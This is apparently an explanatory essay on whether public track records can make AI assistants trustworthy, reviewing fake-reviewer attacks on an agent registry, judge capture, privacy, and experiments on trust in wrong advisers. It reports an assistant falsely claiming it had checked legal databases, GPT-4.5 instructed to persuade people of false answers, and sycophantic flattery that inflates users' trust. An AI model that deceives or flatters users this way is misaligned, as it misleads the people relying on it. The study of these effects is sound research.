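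Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from a common source, a sign that one person may control them. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing these reviewers' feedback left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings. A common source of funds does not prove common control, since a currency exchange can be the first funder of many strangers. But reviewers in the largest groups also gave the same scores and tags to long lists of agents, which strangers would be unlikely to do.

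The designers of ERC-8004 had expected some of this. Their specification warns against averaging everybody's feedback, tells users to choose which reviewers to count, and leaves the rating of reviewers to outside services. According to Xiong and colleagues, those services do not yet exist in the form the specification envisages. They recommend several repairs:

- The registry should use a median or trimmed mean, and cap what each reviewer can contribute.
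- Each rating should refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Influence should cost more as the stakes rise, for example through a deposit that a reviewer forfeits after a successful challenge.
- Accounts with the same funder should count as one reviewer.

Nobody has tested the whole package, and it would need changes before it suited an assistant's record. A median wouldn't work for answers scored right or wrong, because the middle answer is right whether the error rate is 5% or 10%. The requirement for evidence looks more promising. A developer could use its logs to confirm that its assistant gave an answer, and for code or arithmetic the reporter could attach a test that anyone can run. This would make it much harder to invent 56 errors. But a developer could still submit 1,000 easy questions that its assistant answered correctly, so the record keeper would have to choose which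 questions count.

EigenKarma prevents fake accounts' votes from affecting a reader who trusts none of those accounts. As a result, honest newcomers have no influence either, and an attacker has a reason to win over one widely trusted person. Critics also worry about groupthink, since readers may see only what people like them approve of.

### Capture of the judging body

Using expert judges avoids most of the trouble with fake accounts, but it creates a single institution that governments, companies and political movements will want to control. Evans and colleagues take this risk seriously and mention Orwell's Ministry of Truth. In their example, politicians appoint sympathetic judges in a disputed area. The bias could outlast the people who introduced it because early rulings shape later ones, either as precedents or because the institution relies on AI systems it had approved as truthful.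 In a milder form of capture, established companies lobby for expensive rules that keep newcomers out.

They reply in part by limiting what the judges can forbid. An assistant could state almost any view if it added a suitable caveat, such as a warning that the judging body would probably disagree. Judges would base their rulings on outside evidence instead of precedent, mark many of them as provisional, and keep reviewing them. For the commercial problem, they suggest that a government could set the standard and license competing private regulators to enforce it.

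They also lean towards having several bodies, while admitting that this raises the chance that somebody captures at least one. How much that matters depends on how people use the verdicts. If five bodies each have an independent 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%, but the chance that a majority are is below 1%. Five bodies are therefore much safer than one if users see all the verdicts and go with the majority, but more dangerous if a developer can choose its certifier.

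The risk of capture also varies a good deal by subject. Governments have no stake in what `copy()` does to a nested list, and a body that judged only code, arithmetic and quotations would be useful without giving anyone much reason to capture it. But clear evidence does not always prevent political pressure. Evans and colleagues point out that evolution attracts powerful interests even though the evidence for it is unambiguous.

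### Privacy

Judges need to see what the assistant said and usually what the user asked. People ask assistants about their health, debts and marriages, and many do so because nobody else is watching. Evans and colleagues suggest searching the first few hundred conversations after a system's release, but only if the users consent.

In offices, an AI assistant's track record exposes the employees who use the assistant. A security analyst in Ehsan and colleagues' study said that being able to trace who had followed the AI's advice, and why, was extremely useful after an attack. The same analyst warned of a "dark side" in companies that like to watch their staff, and thought the organisation's culture would determine how the records were used. Culture is a weak safeguard because staff can't easily change it. A company could remove the names, but the study's participants used names and job titles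 to decide whose example to follow.

EigenKarma leaks information less obviously, because someone who opens a blank account and upvotes one person can then see roughly whom that person trusts. Its developers replied that participation would have to be voluntary and that the system would probably exclude negative votes. They knew of ways to make this information harder to extract, but none that hid it completely.

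Estimating an assistant's error rate requires little private material. A thousand verified answers are enough, so if a million people use the assistant, only one in a thousand needs to share an answer. Readers of the record need to see only the totals. However, the people willing to share may differ from everyone else. People will share a question about Python more readily than one about a rash, so the record is likely to have the fewest answers on subjects where users would least want to ask another person instead.

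## The view that reputation does not carry over from people to AI

In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025), one of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult. A junior colleague who did this would have trouble finding legal work again, but ChatGPT had no career to damage and went on answering other lawyers' questions.

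Cases like this raise a doubt about public track records that would remain even if nobody faked a rating and every user shared every answer. There are two arguments behind it. The argument about motive is that reputation keeps people honest because they care about their standing, while an assistant loses nothing when its standing falls. The argument about information is that a rating that doesn't deter dishonesty can still help users choose, but only if it describes what they will get, and an assistant's rating may not.

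An online essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), says people should stake some reputation on what they assert so that others can track how reliable they are. The stake and the tracking are easy to confuse, but the stake gives speakers a motive to be right, while the tracking helps everyone else judge whether to believe them. The essay objects that nobody stands behind a language model's text. This means there is no stake, but other people could still track the model's mistakes.

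### Good will, fear and nothing to lose

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, defines trust as reliance on another person's good will, which is narrower than the engineers' sense of the word. People also rely on habits, fear and self-interest. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down. After a poisoning scare, shoppers may keep using the local shop because security guards frighten off poisoners and the owner wants to protect his profits. These shoppers still rely on other people's motives but no longer trust some of those people.

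Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this distinction to AI using three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction based on past performance. The affective account adds good will, and the normative account adds a commitment for which others can hold the trusted party responsible. Ryan argues that AI can satisfy only the rational account, because it can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it and can't be held responsible if it fails. He thinks the rational account describes mere reliance, so he would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". He also worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its developers avoid responsibility.

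One of Ryan's examples is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can predict his behaviour but have no reason to trust him. The example supports Ryan's point about trust, but it also shows that reputation can restrain someone who lacks good will, because this employer acts out of self-interest. So the argument from motive works only if an AI assistant has nothing to lose as well as no good will.

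Butlin and Viebahn (2025) come closer to this view in *AI assertion*. They argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. They say that language models tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds such objections weighty but argues that we should still take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. For reputation, the inability to sanction a model matters more than whether its output counts as an assertion.

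Suppose an online seller can save an amount *e* by cutting a corner. He has a probability *p* of getting a bad rating for it, which would lose him *V* in future profits. Self-interest alone keeps him honest if *pV* > *e*. If he would save $5 and has a 20% chance of losing $40, his expected loss is $8, so he does the job properly. Public ratings raise *V* because more future customers see them. But if an AI assistant has nothing to lose, its *V* stays at zero however many people see its record.

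Ryan's paper is about narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, so his claims about what AI can feel may not hold for every later system. But the argument about reputation requires only that losing a user's trust does not deprive the assistant of anything it would act to keep.

### Schneier's two kinds of trust

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier lists four things that make people behave in a trustworthy way: morals, reputation, laws and security technology. He thinks morals and reputation work from person to person and support what he calls interpersonal trust. Laws and security technology support social trust, which lets strangers deal with each other. Someone who wants a package taken across town can ask a friend whose character she knows or pay the Post Office, but only the paid service can grow into a worldwide delivery system.

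Schneier expects people to treat AI systems as friends when they are services that companies run for profit. A friendly manner would help hide the kind of paid hotel recommendation that worried Manzini and colleagues. He wants to regulate the companies through transparency and safety laws with large enough penalties, and through duties to act in the client's interest like those of doctors and lawyers. He also wants publicly owned AI models.

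Some of Schneier's own examples suggest that reputation is useful beyond dealings between people who know each other, which weakens the objection to a public record for assistants. He credits Uber's rules and technology with making taxi rides safer, and notes that driver and passenger are both "competing for star rankings", which are reputations among strangers. He also writes that corporations are as immoral as the law "and their reputations" let them get away with, which means reputation restrains them to some extent. Bakos and Dellarocas, in *Cooperation Without Enforcement*, compare online reputation directly with litigation as ways of securing quality, because information technology has made customer feedback so cheap to collect and spread. Schneier's argument therefore supports aiming sanctions at companies more than it supports rejecting ratings.

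### Deterring and informing

Economists distinguish hidden quality from hidden action, two problems that ratings might solve. *Reputation feedback and trust in online platforms* illustrates hidden quality with an Airbnb host who knows that his apartment already has a defect and doesn't tell the guest. An example of hidden action is a host who skips the cleaning because the guest won't find out until she arrives. Ratings address the first problem by informing guests, and the second by giving the host a reason to clean.

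Either effect can occur alone. Suppose one assistant is right 95% of the time and another 85%, and users split evenly between them, so they get right answers 90% of the time on average. If someone publishes the two figures and everybody moves to the better assistant, the average rises to 95%, even though neither assistant has improved and fear of a bad reputation has played no part. Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation mechanism design in online trading environments with pure moral hazard*, studied the opposite case. He assumed that everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities, so the reputation system serves only to get sellers to make an effort.

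Defenders of the argument from motive can point to evidence that reputation works among people mainly by deterring bad behaviour. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) concluded that eBay's market improved after the site made its ratings more transparent, mainly because sellers behaved better. Sellers who had worse ratings than others before the change tended to get better ones afterwards, though still worse than other sellers'. *Giving Gossips Their Due* describes an experiment in which accurate information about sellers made buyers more trusting and sellers more trustworthy, but less so than repeated dealings with the same partner did. If assistants can't be deterred, a record of their answers may lose most of its usual benefit.

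That comparison, though, suits eBay sellers better than assistants. A seller decides how carefully to pack each parcel, whereas an assistant's developer settles most of what affects its accuracy before the user types anything, including which model will answer and how much computing it may use. The assistant's accuracy is then closer to the defective apartment than to the skipped cleaning, and users benefit mostly from learning how accurate it is. If there is hidden effort, the developer decides whether to make it.

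So the argument from motive refutes the idea that a bad score will make an assistant more careful, but it doesn't apply to the 95% and 85% example, where users benefited only by choosing better.

### What a rating needs in order to inform

A rating helps the next user only if the rated thing stays the same, raters can judge it, and the next user gets the same thing the raters did. Magnus gives reasons to doubt all three conditions.

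He calls chatbots "moving targets" because their makers may retrain or adjust them between conversations. An old record may then describe a model that is no longer available.

People who can talk like physicists have generally learned some physics, so a fluent style is some evidence of knowledge. Raters lose this clue with a language model, which learns the style from existing text and can produce it whether or not the content is right.

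The third difficulty is that an answer depends on the topic, the wording and the earlier conversation. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label from a handful of philosophy papers, it replied that it had no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a related, much better-known subject, its answer could be quite good, but it then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often terrible. In one exchange it named the three philosophers as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although Rudner and Douglas are in the name of the thesis. Two users who asked about the thesis could therefore have rated very different answers. The example worked with ChatGPT 3.5 throughout 2023, and an assistant that searches the web might well avoid these errors, but earlier conversation affects other models' answers too.

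Magnus uses the example to criticize the common practice of judging a source by testing it on what one already knows. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. But he argues that a chatbot's good answers about inductive risk are little indication of how good its next answers will be. This is a serious problem for a user working from her own experience, but less so for a public record, because a specialist can check the answers about the obscure thesis directly. Magnus says that his survey of methods does not prove that chatbots can't be trusted.

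Changes to a model also make its record less useful without necessarily making it useless. In the example of the two assistants, suppose both companies have updated their models since someone compiled the record. The 95% assistant is still the better one with probability *h*, and otherwise the two have swapped accuracy rates. A user who follows the record gets right answers with probability 0.95*h* + 0.85(1 − *h*). If *h* is 0.8, that is 93%, which still beats the 90% from choosing at random. The record becomes useless only when *h* falls to 0.5.

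Poor judges can even lower the accuracy users get. Suppose one assistant is wrong 5% of the time and another 15%, and users are split evenly between them. If raters notice every mistake by the better assistant but only one in four by the other, because its mistakes sound more convincing, they will record error rates of 5% and 3.75%. Users who believe the record will all move to the worse assistant, and their average accuracy will fall from 90% to 85%. If raters had instead missed half of each assistant's errors, the recorded rates would have been 2.5% and 7.5%, which are too low but in the right order. A record meant only for comparing assistants can therefore still rank them correctly when raters miss many errors, as long as they don't miss a much larger share of one assistant's errors than of another's.

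### Reviews of things that don't care

A good reply to the argument from motive is that people read reviews of restaurants and cars, even though a meal or a car cannot care about a bad review. Cars also satisfy the three conditions for information fairly well. Cars of the same model are built much alike, a tester can measure their braking with instruments, and a buyer next month can get the model that the tester drove.

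A restaurant's quality is less consistent, since the chef may leave or have a bad night, but diners can taste the food. Assistants are harder to rate because the model can change without notice, the answers depend on the conversation, and many users can't tell whether those answers are any good. Reviews could still be useful if they came from people who could judge the answers and if they specified the model, the topic, the date, and enough of the conversation to repeat the test. The argument from information therefore counts against a single star rating for "ChatGPT", but much less against detailed records by competent judges.

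### The company's name and revenue

Soup and cars also have makers who care about the reviews, because the cook may lose customers and the manufacturer may lose sales. Similarly, the company behind an assistant risks its reputation and revenue, so its *V* is well above zero even if the assistant's is not.

Ryan accepts this substitution. He says that eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but can trust the company, much as a passenger who gets bad service may resent the airline without blaming a particular employee. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects to this kind of substitution for speech, arguing that the commitments involved in speech hold between the speakers themselves. Most researchers on the subject instead hold a chatbot's owners responsible for what it says. The objection may matter to someone who feels that the assistant gave her its word, but the company's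 risk of losing money is enough for someone who only wants fewer wrong answers.

How much the company stands to lose depends on which mistakes its customers notice. Suppose a $1 million improvement would prevent 500,000 wrong answers a year, and one in 100 noticed mistakes makes a user cancel a $240 annual subscription. If users notice every mistake, the improvement prevents 5,000 cancellations and saves $1.2 million in the first year. If they notice only one in four, it saves $300,000, and a company that wants its money back within a year won't make the improvement. Customers could learn about the mistakes they would have missed from a record kept by specialists, which could restore the incentive. Deterring the company therefore depends on informing its customers, so the doubts about information weaken this substitute too.

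A company's name is also a poor guide to how well its AI does any one task, because the same name covers coding, medicine and holiday planning. A company could give bad advice on tenancy law for years without losing many of the customers who use its AI for programming. It may even have a financial reason to give bad advice, as when a hotel pays to be recommended. Baier allowed that a shopkeeper might sincerely want his customers to come to no harm, as long as this didn't interfere with his profits. Schneier has less faith in the market, which he says will not provide trustworthy AI on its own.

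### Changing behaviour without a motive

A company can also use ratings to train its model, making the answers that people rated badly less likely. If raters reward accuracy, this does part of what deterrence does for people, but the model doesn't need to fear or want anything for its behaviour to improve.

Deterrence can improve behaviour that nobody rates, which training may not do. A seller who worries about bad ratings packs every parcel carefully, including those for buyers who never rate anything, because he doesn't know in advance who will complain. Training on ratings starts from answers that people have already rated, and helps with other questions only as far as the model generalises from them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tries to supply some of the seller's foresight by pointing out that Claude is in a repeated game. Researchers can test whether this works by studying Claude's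 behaviour, without settling what Claude cares about.

Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving a publicly denounced answer, it may have improved in general, or its makers may have changed only that answer. A user can sometimes tell which by asking about a related case. For example, Python's `copy()` method has the same fault for dictionaries as for lists. If an assistant has stopped recommending `copy()` for nested lists after many complaints but still recommends it for safely copying a dictionary of lists, its record on the first question has improved much more than its understanding of the problem.

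## Can people recognise an unreliable assistant without learning the right answers?

If an assistant gives a wrong answer about a dictionary of lists, only someone who knows how Python handles one will notice. Other users might still sense that the assistant is bad if it contradicts itself, argues weakly or makes a mistake about something they know. If clues like these are enough, the argument from experience could hold even for users who rarely check answers. Psychologists can test this by giving people a bad adviser, withholding the right answers and seeing whether they stop following its advice.

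Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with conversational AI in four experiments with preregistered hypotheses. Participants who never learned the right answers followed an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times. In some earlier experiments, people did learn without feedback which advisers were good, but those advisers gave clues that this assistant did not.

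### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. Another was whether a billiard ball would be smoother than a scale model of the Earth the same size. The questions were hard enough that people in the first experiment got 49% right, no better than guessing.

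Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a window that looked like a messaging app, and answered each one again afterwards. The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to say false things. Participants knew only that the advisor "may not always be correct". They could talk for up to five minutes per question, but averaged 1.2 minutes and about six messages.

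The assistant established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. For these conversations, the researchers picked two questions the participant had got right and two she had got wrong, in each case the ones she had felt surest about. The assistant agreed with her on two of the four, whatever its record.

In the fifth and last conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer. In the first two experiments, this conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about, and the assistant's answer was right for about half the participants.

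Some people would switch without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues put the probability of a chance switch at (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's confidence in her first answer. This probability falls from one half for someone who is guessing to zero for someone who is certain. On the last question of the first experiment, confidence averaged 21%, so about 40% of people would have switched by chance.

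### With and without the right answers

In Experiment 1, 123 psychology undergraduates learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the last question, the assistant persuaded 95% of those who had seen it get everything right, 80% of those who had seen it get half right and 61% of those who had seen it get everything wrong. The difference between the 95% and 61% groups was statistically significant, but the differences between the 80% group and each of the others could have been chance.

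Feedback helped, but less than one might expect. After seeing the assistant pick the wrong one of two answers four times in a row, 61% still chose the assistant's answer the fifth time, well above the 40% expected by chance, though they had good reason to choose the other. They relied on the assistant even though they afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Experiment 2 was the same, except that its 128 students never learned the right answers. The assistant persuaded 90% of people when it had been right every time, 88% when it had been right half the time and 89% when it had always been wrong. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong assistant's success rate had fallen from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations, counting only those in which it disagreed with the participant. In Experiment 2, no group showed a steady change, so there was no sign of gradual learning.

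Comparing these experiments has two weaknesses. They took place at different times, and people might reasonably defer to almost anyone on a question they are unsure about. Experiment 3 dealt with both. The researchers assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not, and the last question was now the one that each student had been most confidently right about. Average confidence in it was 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students had no conversation at all and saw only a hint, a single message that stated an answer without giving reasons. These are the percentages who switched to the wrong answer on the last question:

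| What participants received | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, an assistant's good record made it 46 points more persuasive in conversation. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant was 10 points more persuasive, but this difference was not statistically significant: with only about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. A good record may still help a little when nobody confirms it, but the data rule out an effect close to 46 points.

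Conversation was much more persuasive than a hint. Among students who got no feedback, the assistant talked nearly half out of a correct answer they had felt almost certain of, even after it had given four wrong answers. But feedback also taught people to ignore bad hints, which involve no rapport or argument. Jones and colleagues think people may simply learn whether the assistant's answers reliably indicate the right ones, as they would with a barometer.

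### Whether trust is earned or only lost

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers. The participants were American adults from a recruitment website, with an average age of 37. Some of them acted as advisers and, like the model, had to argue for whichever answer the researchers gave them. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Either all of the adviser's first four answers were correct or only two were. The last question was no longer systematically easier or harder to argue about than the others.

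Across all conversations, including those where the person and the adviser agreed from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. In first conversations, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and human advisers persuaded 50%.

Part of this head start may come from better arguments rather than trust in AI. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, though 94% of those who had talked to the AI recognised it as one. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. Human advisers sometimes defended even a true answer with an invented fact, such as the claim that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

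Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than earned. Their claim that trust starts high is well supported. When people were unsure of an answer, they followed the assistant about 90% of the time without any evidence that it was reliable, so a good record could not have increased their reliance much.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. In Experiment 4, among people who had seen the assistant get everything right, its success rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but this increase was not statistically significant. The comparison was uneven, because the assistant usually argued for the truth in the first conversations but only half the time in the last ones. A fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned in advance, showed a rise from 74% to 90% that just reached significance.

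The table for Experiment 3 also suggests that an assistant can earn trust. Among people who had talked to the always-right assistant, feedback raised the share who switched by 29 points, from 38% to 67%. Among those who had talked to the always-wrong assistant, it lowered the share by 27 points. Confirmed successes raised reliance about as much as confirmed failures lowered it, at least when people were initially sure of their own answer. Feedback may also have made people doubt themselves, since everyone who received it learned that two of their most confident answers were wrong.

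A good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 55% of participants after two right answers and 90% after four, while human advisers persuaded 45% and 51%. Perhaps people expect a machine to be more consistent. Human advisers may also have lost credit for right answers by explaining them badly. Either way, people were willing to judge an AI by its record when they could see it.

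They were much worse at judging why an assistant had been wrong. After Experiment 1, participants rated the likelihood that the always-wrong assistant had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. It had in fact been instructed to argue for wrong answers. Feedback on accuracy may therefore do little to help a user who wants to know whether an assistant serves her interests or those of a business, such as a hotel.

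### Noticing a false claim without blaming the assistant

Even without feedback, people were less likely to be persuaded by false claims than by true ones. Across Experiments 1 and 2, in first conversations where the assistant disagreed with the participant, it persuaded them 84% of the time when its claim was true and 57% when it was false. The assistant had no track record yet and participants had received no feedback, so something in the conversation or in their own knowledge made the false claims less convincing.

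The survey after Experiment 2 also showed some sign of this. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated how often the assistant had been wrong. They gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, but they also gave 4.0 to the one that was right half the time. The result did not replicate in Experiment 3, where these ratings matched the assistant's accuracy only if students had received feedback. However, students without feedback did rate the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive.

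Participants' ability to resist false claims depended on how sure they were of their original answer. Pooling conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that true claims were about one percentage point more persuasive than false ones when people were 50% confident, and about 17 points more persuasive when they were 90% confident. This difference came mostly from people who were confident and right, because those who were confident and wrong were nearly as easy to persuade as anyone else.

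This protects people least on questions they are unsure of, which are the ones they tend to ask assistants about. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions. They were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

Participants who resisted false claims in the early conversations didn't become more sceptical of the assistant. By the last question they were as easy to persuade as people who had heard only true claims. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to decide that the assistant was unreliable. A user might reject one odd claim about her home town and then accept the next answer about pensions.

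Arguing back sometimes exposed a false claim. Across the four experiments, the AI advisers gave up their assigned answer in 8% of the conversations in which it was false, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. They gave up in more than half of the conversations in which they had to defend day 5 for the sourdough starter. Only GPT-4.5 ever gave up. GPT-5 never did in its 702 conversations in Experiment 4, although the researchers had by then removed some of the hardest answers to defend. Everyday assistants aren't instructed to hold a position, and if one apologises whenever a user objects, the apology doesn't help her tell who was right.

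People who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in physics, logic or probability were not. When the assistant's first message flattered the user, the odds that the user would eventually agree were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers controlled for how the user had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered users much less than GPT-4.5 did.

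### Judging an adviser by one's own opinions

People who don't learn the right answers can partly rely on what they already believe. When an adviser contradicts a user, she can lower her opinion of the adviser, and she should lower it more the surer she is of her own answer. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic and test whether people use it.

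In the first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which contained more. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, each with a face and a voice, and could change their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others received no feedback on individual answers.

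More accurate advisers had more influence on both groups, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. Participants also gave more weight to advisers who said "I'm sure" only when they were right. When the people without feedback rated the advisers directly, their ratings followed the same pattern, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Simple agreement can produce this result. Suppose a user is right with probability *a* and an adviser with probability *b*, each question has two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

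*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

The dot task kept participants at about 70% accuracy, so they would agree with an adviser who was 80% accurate on 62% of questions and with one who was 60% accurate on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an eight-point difference in agreement, which takes many questions to notice. After five questions with each adviser, the better one would have agreed with a participant more often only 48% of the time, and the two would have tied another 24% of the time. After 100 questions with each, the number participants had, the better one would be ahead about 86% of the time. Weighting each agreement by confidence makes the comparison more informative.

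Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. Their always-right assistant agreed with each participant on the two early questions she had got right and disagreed on the two she had got wrong. The always-wrong assistant did the reverse. Both agreed with her twice, and she had felt very sure of all four answers, so anyone who judged by agreement would have rated the two assistants the same. The results therefore show that people learned little from the quality of the assistant's arguments, but not that people can never judge an assistant without feedback.

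A real user learns more from whether she agrees with an assistant when she knows the subject well. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 60%. A user who is right 95% of the time will agree with them on 86% and 59% of questions, and about 20 questions with each are enough for that gap to reach twice its standard error. If she is right only 55% of the time, as participants were when they felt at least 90% sure, she will agree with them on 54% and 51% of questions, and she would need about 2,200 questions with each to reach the same threshold. She can judge an assistant quite quickly on subjects she knows, but she has to hope that it does as well on those she doesn't, and Magnus gave reasons to doubt that it will.

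People can also judge advisers by their numerical answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisers gain a reputation with the people they advise. As Jones and colleagues describe it, participants guessed the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and learned which advisers were better without being given the answers. Each adviser offered a year and a range of years. A range from 1100 to 2020 would suggest that the adviser had no idea, and so would a guess of 1450. A guess of 1778 might remind someone of what she half knew.

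The two-choice questions had few clues of this kind, because many people found the wrong answers plausible. In ordinary use, assistants give many dates, prices and quantities, so users will sometimes spot an absurd one. But GPT-4.5 could also give reasons for its answers, and a fluent explanation may make a claim seem believable when it would have looked silly on its own.

### When the user and the assistant make the same mistakes

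Agreement measures accuracy only when the user and her adviser make different mistakes. A programmer who shares an assistant's mistake about `copy()` will count the answer in its favour, and she may trust a better assistant less for correctly warning her.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested shared mistakes in a second dot experiment with another 46 people. They set each adviser's accuracy and its rate of agreement with the participant separately, at 80% or 60%. Two of the advisers differed only in how often they agreed with the participant's mistakes. In every ten questions, a participant would get about seven right, and each adviser agreed with 5.5 of those answers on average. Of the three wrong answers, the first adviser agreed with 2.5 and the second with only 0.5. As a result, the first adviser was right 60% of the time and agreed with the participant 80% of the time, while the second was right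 80% of the time and agreed 60% of the time.

People without feedback rated the agreeable advisers as more competent, and their ratings showed no sign that they had noticed who was accurate. Their decisions slightly favoured accurate advisers, but agreement had a larger effect. Feedback made people much more sensitive to accuracy, but they still rated an agreeable adviser more highly than an equally accurate one who disagreed more often.

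Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar effect with AI. They asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After making a prediction, each person saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. People in a pilot study had felt sure about the first 20 cases. Three versions of the model were each right on 70% of these cases, but matched the majority's prediction on 40%, 70% or 100% of them.

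All three versions of the model then made identical predictions on ten harder cases. People who had seen the model agree with them most often were about half a standard deviation more willing to adopt its predictions than those who had seen it agree least. They also thought it more accurate, more reliable and easier to understand. Agreement also made people more likely to accept the model's wrong predictions.

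An assistant could do very well by this standard through *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the cost of accuracy. Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and a sycophantic assistant always repeats her opinion. It will be right 70% of the time and agree with her 100% of the time. A second assistant that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes independent of hers, will agree with her on 66% of two-choice questions. If she judges by agreement, the less accurate assistant looks 34 points better. Most assistants don't agree with everything, but even occasional sycophancy pushes her estimate of an assistant's accuracy in the wrong direction, and more experience won't correct it.

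A little outside information can help people recognise an unreliable assistant. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. People relied more on the model when the figure was 80%, and Lu and Yin found no significant overall effect of how often it had agreed with them earlier. Among people told 80%, those whose model had often disagreed with them seemed to rely on it slightly more, perhaps because they had begun to doubt themselves, but this difference could have been chance.

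That is encouraging for public records, because one published number produced much of the benefit without anyone marking individual answers. But the number described the exact model and kind of question the participants faced. It also didn't show which predictions were wrong, so it could correct how much participants relied on the model overall more easily than how well they told right predictions from wrong ones (their resolution).

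### From five conversations to everyday use

Experiments 1 to 3 of Jones and colleagues used undergraduates at a single American university. Experiment 4 had older participants, but everyone who received advice also received feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback comes only from the students. The students received no extra money for right answers and might have been more careful if a mistake had mattered to them. But people in Lu and Yin's first experiment still relied on agreement even though they could earn an extra dollar for a correct prediction.

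OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 had a similar initial advantage, which suggests that assistants' early persuasiveness was not specific to the older model, but the researchers did not test GPT-5 without feedback.

Some features of the experiments made the bad assistant harder to recognise than it would be in everyday use. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, and the assistant was instructed to defend its answer. An assistant that makes an ordinary mistake may answer differently when asked again in a new chat, and users can check its answer against a second assistant or a textbook. Users may also have better information about easier subjects than these students had about deliberately tricky questions.

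The experiments made detection easier in another way, because the unreliable assistant gave four wrong answers out of four. Hardly any assistant that people choose to use is wrong every time. If an assistant is wrong once in ten answers and its mistakes are independent, a user has a 59% chance of encountering no mistakes in five conversations. If the conversation alone did not let her recognise an assistant that was always wrong, it is unlikely to let her recognise one that is wrong a tenth of the time.

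Five short conversations in one session also can't show what people learn over months, when they get delayed feedback that the experiments left out. This feedback can be hard to interpret. Code that crashes an hour later is fairly clear evidence of a bad answer, but someone who follows an assistant's advice on a job application and doesn't get an interview may never know whether the advice was bad or the other candidates were better.

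## Do citations and stated confidence move trust in the right direction?

That applicant could have judged the advice before using it if the assistant had linked to the employer's hiring guide or admitted that it was guessing. Citations and statements of confidence arrive with the answer, so the user doesn't have to wait for the outcome. But they improve calibration only if they raise trust in right answers more than in wrong ones. Even an unopened link can do this if assistants attach links mainly to true claims. Otherwise, someone has to open the link and read the page.

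### What links do to trust

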